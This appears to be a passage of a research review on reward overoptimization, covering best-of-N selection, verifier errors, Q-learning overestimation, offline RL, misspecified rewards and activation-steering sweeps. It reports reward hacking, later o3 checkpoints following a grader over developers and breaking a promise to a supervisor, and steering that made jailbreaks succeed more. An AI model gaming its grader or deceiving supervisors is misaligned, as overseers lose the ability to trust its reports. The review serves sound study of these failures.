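| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 5.9 |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 |

For the last three, picking an answer at random was better than any selection by score. Nemotron has 340 billion parameters, so a large scorer isn't necessarily safe. Starling belongs to the same family as the reward model whose scores looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues. Light-tailed scores evidently don't guarantee that the highest-scoring answers are good.

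*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes improvement followed by decline as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. Gui and colleagues found more varied results, with no clear decline within 32 candidates for most combinations and decline from the start for some. Declines could still appear with larger pools, because a flaw confined to the top 0.1% of the ranking has little effect until the search draws about 1,000 candidates.

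Tail calibration also helped decide when to stop. Gui and colleagues used half the questions to choose a maximum number of candidates and the other half to test it. In the six problematic combinations, the limit raised accuracy by about 9 points compared with always using 32 candidates. Ordinary ranking accuracy identified the cases that needed a limit almost as well, scoring 0.97 to tail calibration's 0.98 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The earlier scorer with rare large errors looked good on ordinary tests but failed under search. Such scorers seem uncommon in these data, where most of the scorers that failed under search were visibly poor at ranking programs in general.

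In a separate experiment, a scorer's reliability depended heavily on how its input was presented. A reward model called Tulu scored 256 answers to each of 500 math problems. With the problem included alongside each answer, accuracy peaked at 64 candidates and showed no clear decline afterward. With the answers alone, it peaked at 4 candidates and was 6 points lower by 256. The unfamiliar format may have mattered more than the missing problem, because the clear decline disappeared when Gui and colleagues masked the problem but kept the usual conversation format.

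### Wrong answers that pass the check

Some systems generate answers to a problem until a verifier accepts one. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer, the system stops looking for a right one. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) examines how such mistakes affect systems that divide a fixed number of attempts among many problems.

The simplest approach is to try all the unsolved problems in turn. A better one uses past results from a related model to concentrate on problems that look solvable. On hard math problems, with an average of 16 attempts per problem and a perfect verifier, this raised the share solved by as much as 12 points. Bae then made the verifier accept a small percentage of wrong answers. The table shows how many points the informed approach gained over taking turns:

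| Model answering | No wrong answers accepted | 1% accepted | 2% accepted | 5% accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-1.4B | 11.1 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 0.6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 11.7 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2B | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 0.0 |

Rejecting 20% of right answers, by contrast, did little or no damage, because the system could simply try again.

A 5% error rate does so much damage because right answers are rare. Pythia-1.4B solves these problems on only 1.3% of its attempts. On a first pass through all the problems, a verifier that accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones would accept nearly four wrong answers for every right one. Repeated attempts make this worse, because after 16 attempts at a problem the model can't solve, there is a 56% chance that the verifier has accepted a wrong answer. Most of the unsolvable problems then drop out with false solutions, and the informed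 approach loses its advantage in avoiding them.

The table shows that an advantage disappears, not that the true score falls as search increases. It is still relevant to the effect of stronger search, because people have the most reason to search hard on difficult problems, where a given rate of false acceptance does the most damage.

Learned verifiers performed poorly on hard problems. Bae screened nine reward models on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, using questions that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model got right less than 20% of the time. The reward models distinguished right from wrong answers no better than chance. The system solved 23% of a slightly broader set of hard questions with a perfect verifier and an average of two attempts per question. With a reward model set to accept 5% of wrong answers, it solved 1% and falsely marked 8% as solved. The best learned verifier did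 better on hard math problems, where the system solved 13% and falsely marked 7% as solved, compared with 26% solved with a perfect verifier.

### Searching for better images

Image generators often start from random noise, so a system can produce many images for one prompt by varying the noise. *Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) compared several scorers for choosing among such images, including ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences. Selecting with ImageReward raised the chosen images' average ImageReward score from 0.33 to about 1.22 within the first batch of candidates, after which the score stayed flat for the rest of a five-minute search. Images chosen with two other scorers reached ImageReward scores of only about 0.65 and 0.59.

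The measured gain was largest when the same model selected and graded the images. It was 270% when ImageReward did both, and 40% and 26% for the other two scorers. When general-purpose vision-language models, which did none of the grading, selected the images, the gains were 6–14% under all three grading methods. Rawal and colleagues also observed that the images ImageReward chose tended toward one narrow visual style, whatever the prompt.

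They suspect overoptimization, but the flat curve is not evidence of it by the usual definition, because the proxy score had also stopped rising. Their results show more clearly that a large gain on the scorer used for selection may come with a much smaller real improvement.

Selecting among finished images keeps the search within what the generator normally produces. A search can also follow the scorer's gradient, repeatedly adjusting the starting noise to raise the score. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) reports that using this method with a scorer called PickScore can raise the score while the picture collapses into visual noise. *MIRA* (2025) gives a milder example, in which a search for attractive pictures of a fly reached a high aesthetic score but the pictures no longer followed the prompt. A scorer that works well for choosing among samples may therefore still fail under even a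 fairly short gradient search.

### How well a gold scorer represents an intended goal

A gold scorer gives experimenters a "true" score for every output at any level of search, which they almost never have otherwise. They also control the small scorer's size and training data, so they know where its errors come from. The experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues are therefore good evidence about what happens when one network imperfectly copies another's scoring.

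Experiments that use a gold scorer are weaker evidence about human intentions. The gold scorer is itself a reward model trained to predict preferences, and it may share errors with the smaller model. If both overrate long replies, longer replies will look like a real improvement in the results. Part of a measured decline could also be the gold scorer's own error, because a strong search finds unusual replies that it may score too low. Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models for every role, which makes shared errors more likely. Aouad and colleagues used a Llama-based gold scorer and Qwen proxies, which should reduce the overlap but doesn't rule it out.

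A gold scorer is probably also easier to copy than a human goal. Its preferences are already the output of a neural network, and in the basic setup its judgments are always consistent. Human judges disagree and change their minds, and they care about things that a short comparison of two replies doesn't reveal. A scorer trained on human judgments may therefore have larger errors than one of the same size trained on a gold scorer's judgments.

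Tasks with checkable answers avoid the circularity, since an answer is right or wrong regardless of its reward model score. Experiments on these tasks gave mixed results. The step scorer produced gains, and selection was mostly harmless in the combinations that Gui and colleagues tested, but there were serious failures in programming and on very hard problems. These experiments are also limited to correctness, which is a narrow goal, and most of what people want from an AI system can't be checked against an answer key.

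Even with a reliable true score, a scorer can appear to get worse when it hasn't. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) gives an example from grade-school math, where a successful solution had to meet several conditions, including a required format. One scorer checked only the format. Training raised the share of properly formatted solutions from 42% to 98%, and the scorer's ability to tell successes from failures fell from 0.92 to 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. The scorer still separated badly formatted solutions from successful ones almost perfectly, but nearly all the remaining failures had other faults, which it wasn't designed to detect. Even a perfect format checker would have dropped to 0.52. Before concluding that optimization has exposed a scorer's errors, an experimenter has to check that the mix of failures hasn't changed.

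Finally, a gold scorer rates one reply at a time and doesn't measure what happens after someone acts on the reply. A fall in the gold score shows that search has made replies worse by the gold model's standard, but not how much damage the same error would do in an agent that acts in the world. That damage depends on the consequences of the agent's actions, which these experiments don't include.

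## Training that exploits errors in a learned value function

When a program searches against a fixed scorer, it can pick an overrated option, but the search doesn't change the scorer's errors. Some training methods instead search over their own value estimates and use the results to update them, so an overestimate can spread to other estimates and grow during training.

### How Q-learning inflates its own estimates

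Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, estimates a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s. The value should equal the total discounted reward the agent will collect from then on. After each step, the method moves its estimate toward a target, which combines the reward r it just received with the highest value it finds in the next situation s′:

$$r + g \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

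Here g is the discount factor, and the maximum is a one-step search over the method's own estimates.

Suppose the next situation offers four actions, each truly worth 10, and each estimate is off by a random amount spread evenly between −1 and 1. Every estimate is right on average, but the highest of the four averages 10.6. With m equally good actions and independent errors of up to e in either direction, the highest estimate is too high by an average of

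$$e\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

Thrun and Schwartz described this problem in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (1993).

Q-learning copies the excess into the value of whichever action led to that situation, so the next round of updates starts from an inflated value. If every situation has four such actions, and every round brings fresh errors of the same size, the average overestimate b settles where

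$$b = g\,(b + 0.6), \qquad \text{so} \qquad b = \frac{0.6\,g}{1-g}$$

With g = 0.9, the average overestimate is 5.4, although the random errors never exceed 1. With g = 0.99, it is 59.4.

This inflation does harm because it is uneven. It is greater where there are more actions to choose from or where the estimates are noisier. Suppose one action leads to a reliable payoff of 0.5, and another leads to a choice among four worthless actions with the noisy estimates above. The second action's estimated value averages 0.6, so it looks better. An agent that can act in the world will try it, get nothing, and gradually lower its estimate.

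*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) removes the inflation by keeping two sets of estimates that learn from different experience. One set picks the action with the highest estimate, and the other supplies that action's value. In the example with four actions each worth 10, the second set's error for the chosen action is zero on average, so the target averages 10. If the actions differ in value, the target can be too low because the first set sometimes picks a worse action.

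The double estimator works only to the extent that the errors in its two sets of estimates are independent. It would therefore do little about approximate alignment, because two networks with the same limited capacity would probably overrate the same actions.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from recorded experience without trying actions itself. This is useful where mistakes are harmful or expensive, as in medicine or robotics, but it means the agent can't correct an overestimate by trying the action and seeing a worse result than it predicted. The recordings usually cover only some of the possible actions in each situation, so the agent has to guess the values of the rest.

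Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called the resulting mistakes extrapolation error. In one test, they trained two agents side by side with the same algorithm and data. The agent whose actions generated the data learned well, while the one that only received it did much worse. Only the first agent could find out when it had overrated an action.

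Offline learning makes the maximum in Q-learning more dangerous. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the maximum always favors overestimated actions, but offline, the chosen action may also be one that never occurs in the data. The training target then depends on a guess about that action's value. *SMAC* (2026) adds that an inflated target can teach the agent to choose such actions more often.

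One remedy is to limit the actions that the value function is used to choose from. BCQ, a method from Fujimoto and colleagues, trains a generative model to imitate the recorded actions, draws candidates from it, and allows a second network to adjust each candidate only slightly.

Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2020, changes the values instead. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

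$$\alpha\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{policy}}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{data}}[Q(s,a)]\bigr)$$

Reducing this penalty lowers the values of actions the current policy favors and raises those of recorded actions. The constant α sets the penalty's strength. Training deliberately gives unfamiliar actions low values, so they seldom have the maximum value.

Such caution has drawbacks. *RankQ* (2026) points out that the penalty has no lower limit, so prolonged training can push some values low enough to distort what the agent learns. The penalty also treats unfamiliar actions as equally bad, even if some are better than anything in the data. Both remedies keep the search away from the value function's largest overestimates, much as MuZero's policy prior kept its search among moves that the program predicted well, but they don't make the value function accurate about unfamiliar actions.

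### Varying the number of candidate actions

Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020), in *EMaQ*, simplified BCQ so that a single number, N, controls how hard it searches. A generative model proposes N actions resembling the recorded ones, and the method takes the one with the highest learned value, both when it computes training targets and when the finished agent acts. For problems small enough to store every value in a table, they proved that the ideal version never gets worse as N increases. If performance falls in practice, the cause must be something the proof leaves out, such as errors in the learned values.

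They tried values of N from 5 to 400 on simulated robots. With data from a HalfCheetah robot that had moved at random, choosing among five actions raised the return from 0 to 2,000. As N grew, performance kept improving on some datasets but tended to decline on those that combined experience from half-trained and fully trained agents.

Ghasemipour and colleagues found that this decline had more ordinary causes than the exploitation of value errors for two of the three robots. HalfCheetah learned more slowly with a large N and was still improving when training ended. Hopper's poor results largely disappeared when each update used 256 examples instead of 100. Only Walker improved to a high level during training and then fell very low, as one would expect if value errors were building up.

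Performance also depended on which type of generative model proposed the candidate actions. With an older type, performance never rose steadily with N, although both types imitated the recorded behavior about equally well. Ghasemipour and colleagues suspect that the older type proposed more actions outside the data, where the value estimates were unreliable.

N also affects training in this experiment, so each N produces a different value function. A poor result at N = 400 could therefore come from worse values or from stronger selection among them.

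Kim, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Adjoint Guidance Flow*, held the values fixed. They studied robot-control models that take camera images and an instruction and produce a short sequence of movements. For each task, they trained a critic, a value function that predicts how likely a sequence is to lead to success. They then froze both the model and the critic, and had the critic choose among 4, 8 or 16 sequences at each decision. With a model called MolmoAct2, the percentage of successful attempts collapsed:

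| Task group | No selection | 4 candidates | 8 candidates | 16 candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | 75.4 | 10.4 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Object | 83.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Spatial | 75.8 | 5.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| LIBERO-10 | 65.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On the Goal tasks, the critic's predicted advantage for the chosen sequence over the average candidate rose from 0.224 with 4 candidates to 0.446 with 16. Some increase would occur with any critic, but success fell at the same time.

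Single fatal movements alone can't explain a collapse this severe. Suppose that every failure without selection came from one fatal movement, and that the critic chose such a movement whenever it was among the four candidates. Success on the Goal tasks would then fall from 75.4% to about 32% (0.754⁴) at worst. Actual success was 10.4%, so many of the selected movements were probably harmful only in combination. For example, a robot might recover from one awkward grip but not from a long series of them.

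Kim and colleagues blame overoptimization. They believe the critic was accurate only for movements well covered by its training data, and that selection favored rare movements that the critic overrated. They ruled out some simpler explanations, such as the critic ranking movements in reverse order. When the same critics made small corrections to the model's movements instead of choosing among whole candidates, the success rate rose by about one percentage point.

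They had also checked that critics gave higher values to successful attempts than to failed ones. That check mostly compares different situations, such as a robot holding an object and one that has dropped it. Selecting actions requires the critic to rank them within the same situation, which is harder, so a critic can pass the check and still rank actions badly.

The collapse didn't occur with the other two models. With whichever of the three candidate counts worked best for each task group, selection changed their success rates by −0.4 to +1.6 percentage points. A learned value function can therefore fail disastrously under very light selection, but this isn't the usual result, even in this study.

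A more conservative score can make a much larger search useful. *GEM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored each action by the average of several value networks, minus a penalty for disagreement among them, plus a bonus for resembling the recorded data. Average performance on simulated walking and maze tasks improved as the search grew to about 1,024 candidate actions, after which the gains shrank. Without the bonus, the search more often selected actions poorly supported by the data. Removing the penalty could also lower performance, even when the selected actions still resembled the data.

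Other recent evidence is weaker. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a decline with too many candidates in a driving simulator, but the drop in reward, from 0.52 with 30 candidates to 0.48 with 100, was within the margins of error. In *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (2025), a critic chose among four next steps for a programming agent. This selection raised the average value the critic assigned even to failed attempts, and the paper suggests repeatedly retraining the critic on the misleading attempts found by the search.

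### Fixed proxies and more capable agents

Agents can also exploit an inaccurate reward function that stays fixed throughout training. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt gave agents hand-written proxy rewards that differed from the intended ones, and varied the agents' capability by changing their network size, training time, action precision and observation quality. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower intended reward. In some cases, the intended reward dropped abruptly once capability passed a threshold.

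In one example, the agent controlled a car joining a highway in a traffic simulation. The proxy was the average speed of all the cars, while the true goal was short journeys. Agents with smaller networks merged, but those with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This let the more numerous highway cars go faster but left the stopped car stuck.

The abrupt drops are worrying because tests on weaker agents might not reveal them. But they are not inevitable, since Gao and colleagues found that the larger of their two language models exploited its scorer no more than the smaller one. The analogy with approximate alignment is also imperfect, because Pan and colleagues kept the proxy the same as the network grew. A larger network that learned its own objective might also represent that objective more accurately.

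Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained the 8-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, and ignored whether the answer was right. The true reward was +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. Over one training run, the proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero.

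Accuracy on 320 new questions fell from 50% before training to 7% afterward, mostly because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%. The proxy rewarded responses longer than the limit of 256 tokens (the word fragments that language models write in), so the model often ran out of space before giving an answer. Sahoo and Shenk could not tell whether the model had also learned to avoid committing to an answer. Testing it with a higher limit would help settle this, but they left that for later work.

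The size of the fall depends on how the true score is defined. Accuracy fell by 43 points because it counts a missing answer as wrong. Under the +1, −1 and 0 scoring, the same figures imply a much smaller fall, from about 0.10 to 0.03, because the model was already close to guessing. The experiment shows the danger of rewarding appearance, but the error was in the reward the researchers wrote. A model can learn to write longer responses without having a learned objective or searching for ways to satisfy one.

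### When the objective itself changes

A fall in the true score between early and late training is harder to explain than one that occurs when only the search budget changes, because training also changes the weights. The updated policy leads the agent into different situations, where the scorer may be less accurate even if the agent searches no harder. New experience can also correct old errors, which hides the effect that a search experiment would reveal. In some language-model training, developers update the scorer too, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that the model and the scorer may then develop shared blind spots.

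Training may also change what the system is trying to achieve. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for such a change in OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason before answering. They examined four versions from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. For each version, they investigated whether it followed the wishes of its developers and users or the preferences of the grader, the automated process that scores answers in training. Ordinary tests can't distinguish these motives when the grader rewards what the developers want.

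They therefore gave two copies of the same checkpoint opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents describing a grader that preferred one coding style and developers who preferred another, and trained the other on documents with these preferences reversed. The documents never showed a model acting on the preferences. If each copy then wrote code in the style it believed the grader preferred, the checkpoint was following the grader.

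Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints followed the grader's preferences more when the documents described a conflict between those preferences and what developers wanted, what users wanted or what European law required. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. When the documents described a conflict between two of these other authorities, the results changed comparatively little over the run, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

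A further test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Checkpoint | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the documents described developers who wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint was far more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. A test that gave the model an incentive to falsify reports showed a similar pattern.

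Højmark and colleagues studied only one training run, mostly with short programming tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. Their method measures how strongly beliefs about the grader affect behavior, but not whether the model contains an explicit objective or searches for actions that score well on it.

The results still offer another explanation for a growing gap between proxy and true scores during training. The later model's goal may have shifted toward winning the grader's approval, rather than the model searching harder with the same slightly wrong goal. Winning approval is a separate goal, not an inaccurate copy of the one its developers intended.

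## Sweeps of steering strength

In activation steering, researchers find a direction in a network's activations that corresponds to some trait or goal, then push the activations along it while the network runs. The trained weights stay fixed, and a single number, the steering strength, sets the size of the push. Increasing the steering strength seems like a direct way to see what happens when a network pursues a slightly wrong goal harder.

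### How steering works

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, describe the usual recipe. To steer a model toward writing safe code, for example, researchers collect one set of texts that show safe behavior and another that show malicious behavior. They run the model on both sets and record its activations at one layer. Averaging the activations over each set gives two points, μ₊ for the safe texts and μ₋ for the malicious ones, and the steering direction is the difference between them, v = μ₊ − μ₋. While the model answers a new prompt, the researchers add a multiple of v to its activations h at the same layer:

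$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The multiplier α is the steering strength.

A sweep of α might expose errors in the direction, because raising α scales up any unwanted part of v along with the rest. Suppose v = u + w, where u represents joy and w represents exclamation marks, which happened to be common in the joyful texts. Steering then adds αu + αw. A small amount of w may barely affect what the model writes, but a large enough amount will change it. If v has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the correct direction (1 would be a perfect match), the unwanted part has a length of only 0.14. At a strength of 10, its length is 1.4, which is more than the length of the entire vector added at a strength of 1.

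Real directions can have much larger errors. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) computed directions for compassion and honesty in two ways, by subtracting the averages of two sets of activations and by training a simple classifier to tell the sets apart. The two methods gave nearly the same direction for compassion, but for honesty in Qwen3.6-27B the average cosine similarity was only 0.80, an angle of about 37 degrees. If there is one correct honesty direction, at least one of the two estimates must be off by 18 degrees or more.

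An error of this kind may lie in the researchers' estimate rather than in the network. A network could represent honesty perfectly and still behave badly when researchers steer it along a poorly estimated direction. Approximate alignment concerns errors in the network's own representation, and a sweep alone doesn't show which kind of error is present.

### What a harder push does to word probabilities

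Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyze a simplified language model that reproduces the word probabilities in its training data exactly. Its vocabulary divides into separate concepts, and each context contains words from only one of them. The effect of steering on a token z depends on how well z separates the two sets of contexts used to compute the direction:

$$M(z) = \text{average of } \log p(z) \text{ over the positive set} \;-\; \text{average of } \log p(z) \text{ over the negative set}$$

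Steering multiplies each token's probability by a factor that depends on M, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

This is also the distribution that maximizes the average of M minus 1/α times the KL divergence from the unsteered model. In the simplified model, steering more strongly therefore gives the same result as optimizing harder for M, even though steering doesn't compare options.

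The formula explains the main theorem. A token's probability rises with α as long as its M is above the average M of the steered distribution. That average keeps rising with α, so it eventually exceeds the M of almost every token, and those tokens' probabilities peak and then fall. Tokens outside the target concept have lower M and peak earlier, which helps moderate steering stay on topic. Only the tokens with the highest M keep gaining, and at very high strengths they take all the probability.

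To see how this can go wrong, suppose again that the joyful texts contained many exclamation marks, so that the exclamation mark has the highest M:

| Strength α | "happy" (M = 2) | "sunny" (M = 1) | Exclamation mark (M = 3) | All other tokens (M = 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 5% | 0.1% | 85% |
| 1 | 42% | 8% | 1% | 49% |
| 2 | 77% | 5% | 6% | 12% |
| 4 | 64% | 0.6% | 35% | 0.2% |
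| 8 | 3% | under 0.1% | 97% | under 0.1% |

At a strength of 2, steering makes the model's output much more joyful, and the flaw in the direction has little visible effect. At 8, the output is almost entirely exclamation marks. The theorem's assumptions ensure that the winning token always belongs to the target concept, but real words and punctuation marks can't be sorted so clearly into those that belong to a concept and those that don't.

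The combined probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve as α increases, then levels off. Cross-entropy, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, grows with the square of α when α is small, so doubling a small α roughly quadruples the increase. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily harms general performance. In their setting, the model already predicts its training data perfectly, so any direction that changes its predictions would make it worse. A loss of general ability therefore doesn't show that the direction was wrong.

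Real language models also rescale their activations to a standard size before predicting the next token. If αv is large enough, it outweighs the rest of the activations, so after rescaling they depend only on v. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the model's output then no longer depends on the prompt.

### Checks on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They steered toward 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics, and usually computed each direction from 500 texts per set.

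The rise and fall in individual tokens' probabilities appeared in all the model families. Cross-entropy, measured on a million tokens of web text, was lowest near zero strength, rose in both directions and then leveled off, as the theory predicts. The S-shaped curve for whole concepts appeared less consistently, though still in most cases. Results were cleaner for joy than for lying, and were poor when the researchers steered an early layer. At some strengths, a hyphen or a period became the most likely next token and the output degenerated.

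The prediction about which tokens strong steering favors was only partly right. At the final layer, steering favored the tokens that best separated the two sets of texts. At middle layers, where most people steer, it generally favored other tokens, although many were still related to the concept. Strong steering toward joy favored "happiness" and "laughter". Steering toward optimism favored "cheerful" but also "religious", and steering toward lying favored "absurd", "thieves" and "truth". Such a list shows what else a direction contains, but not whether optimism and religion were mixed together in the network or in the sample texts.

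As steering pushed a small Gemma model harder toward evil, the share of answers judged evil rose, dipped and rose again. The first rise was mostly a measurement error. Early in the sweep, the model wrote words such as "cold" and "sad", and the language model judging the answers counted them as evil. Clearer instructions to the judge removed most of that rise. If the sweep had stopped at the dip, stronger steering would have appeared to reduce evil answers.

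### Honesty, compassion and other traits

Bas and Novak (2025) ran the widest sweep, covering 50 behaviors, in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at strengths from 1 to 20 toward personality traits, personas such as a pirate, public figures, writing styles and misaligned behaviors such as deception. Another model rated each answer for coherence, relevance to the question and how strongly it showed the target behavior.

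On average, the trait score rose at low strengths, peaked and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell from the start and approached zero at the highest strengths. Averaged over all trials, steered answers scored 49 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 when the researchers asked for the trait in the prompt. Relevance was 44, compared with 79 to 82 with prompting. A few behaviors, mostly related to formatting, kept improving with stronger steering.

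Loss of coherence explains the falling trait score more simply than overoptimization does. A model that can no longer write a coherent sentence can't express a personality either. The trait score is the proxy here, and it declined along with everything else.

Bas and Novak also found that directions computed from more examples tolerated stronger steering. This would make sense if errors in the direction caused the damage, since averaging over more texts cancels their peculiarities. Similarly, reward models trained on more comparisons can support more search. But the measured difference between the two sets of examples also shrank as the data grew. If the directions became shorter, the same strength meant a smaller push, which would delay the collapse without making the directions more accurate.

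Herbster and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring strength in units of the distance between the averages of the two sets. They studied Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B under system prompts that told the models to misbehave. In the honesty tests, the model had made a mistake in an earlier session, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and was told to hide the mistake from the user. In the compassion tests, it was told to be dismissive toward people in distress.

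They compared three ways of using the same direction. The first adds a fixed push to every token. The second leaves a token alone if its activations already look honest (or compassionate) and otherwise moves them to a set target. The third also acts only on tokens that fall short, but pushes each one in proportion to how far it falls short. For Llama, with the best settings they found for each method, the results were:

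| Method | Honesty | MMLU under honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU under compassion steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 24 | 82 | 25 | 82 |
| Fixed push | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
| Move to target | 77 | 66 | 75 | 78 |
| Proportional push | 62 | 79 | 71 | 82 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. With instructions to behave well and no steering, the model scored 93 for honesty and 81 for compassion.

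At higher strengths, the fixed push toward compassion lowered the MMLU score below 25%, the score expected from guessing among four answers, and lengthened replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. The proportional push kept the MMLU score much closer to normal throughout. Since the methods use the same direction, an error in that direction can't fully explain the fixed push's losses. Much of the damage came from pushing tokens that needed no push. The move-to-target method's large loss under honesty steering supports this, because it arose when the method needlessly corrected ordinary exam text that fell on the "dishonest" side of the boundary.

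Steering can change decisions as well as wording. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), steering a model toward altruism made it share more money in economic games, and the effect on rated altruism was strongest at strengths between 0 and 3. Steering away from altruism had weaker and less consistent effects, so selfishness may not simply be the opposite direction. Output quality fell sharply at extreme steering strengths.

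Steering strengths from different studies are not comparable. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that answers turned to gibberish beyond a strength of 0.4, while *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of steering against flattery, reports degraded output in some conditions at 500. The effect of a given strength depends on the length of the direction vector, the size of the model's activations, and how many layers and tokens are steered.

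The usual checks can also miss a side effect. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) used five steering methods to stop models from refusing harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The models became more helpful, kept their general abilities and still refused openly harmful requests. But jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, worked much more often, even when the researchers designed the steering to preserve refusals of harmful requests. The direction that reduced refusals of harmless requests evidently also weakened refusal somewhat in general, and ordinary harmful requests didn't reveal this. Of all the side effects in these studies, this one most resembles a slightly wrong goal, because the model stayed competent and the error appeared only in unfamiliar situations, even without extreme steering.

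### A direction for cheese in a maze

A model may have traits like honesty and compassion without searching for actions that score well on them. An older paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), looked for something closer to a goal in a small network trained to find cheese in mazes. The cheese was always near the top-right corner during training, and when researchers later placed it elsewhere, the network sometimes headed for the corner instead.

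The researchers computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese. When they subtracted this vector from the activations as the network ran, the network ignored the cheese. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two tiles of its position in the original maze. It therefore seems to represent the presence of cheese at a particular spot, not the value the network places on cheese. Increasing the vector's strength would change what the network perceives, but wouldn't show how much it values cheese.

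A second vector came closer to representing a preference. The researchers altered a maze so that a path led to the extreme top-right square, then subtracted the network's activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding the difference to the network's activations made it head more strongly toward the corner, and a vector from one maze often worked in others. They suggest that the network represents how much priority to give the corner. If so, this is proxy alignment, not approximate alignment.

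### Guidance strength in diffusion planners

Diffusion planners produce a whole sequence of situations and actions by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, as many image generators do. Some also use a learned estimate of how good a plan is, with a strength setting that multiplies the estimate's influence.

Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, explain how such a planner favors good plans. A second network learns to predict a plan's return, the total reward it will earn. At each step, the planner computes the gradient g, the change to the unfinished plan that would raise the predicted return fastest, and shifts the plan that way:

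$$\text{next plan} \approx \mu + \omega\,\Sigma\,g$$

Here μ is the plan the diffusion model would otherwise move to, and Σ is the amount of noise at that step. The guidance scale ω corresponds to steering strength. Unlike adding the same vector every time, this is a search, because the gradient changes as the plan changes and the planner keeps moving toward plans with higher predicted return.

Guided plans can fail even if the return network has learned its training target exactly. Suppose an unfinished plan is equally likely to end with a return of 0 or 4. The usual training method teaches the network to predict the average, 2. But to produce plans in proportion to the exponential of their return, the planner needs the logarithm of the average exponential, which is about 3.3. Lee and Choi prove that the resulting error in the gradient can grow with the square root of the number of dimensions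 in the plan. The error can make plans unlike the recorded data, and in mazes it can produce routes that pass through walls.

Their remedy moves each unfinished plan back toward similar plans in the data. In AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze, this raised a two-level planner's average score from 55 to 87 without retraining. The method doesn't change the value predictions, so better predictions can't explain the gain.

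Tagle, Ruiz-del-Solar and Tobar (2025), in *Diffusion Self-Weighted Guidance for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, swept the guidance scale itself. Their diffusion model generates single actions instead of whole plans. Alongside each action it generates a weight, which is higher for actions that a learned value function considers better than usual, and the guidance favors actions with high weights. They trained the model once for each task and then changed only the scale. The average scores were:

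| Guidance scale | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walking and running robots | 63.8 | 72.0 | 72.9 | 73.1 | 71.2 | 69.2 | 68.8 |
| AntMaze | 24.6 | 37.9 | 69.6 | 68.0 | 67.3 | 61.8 | 57.8 |

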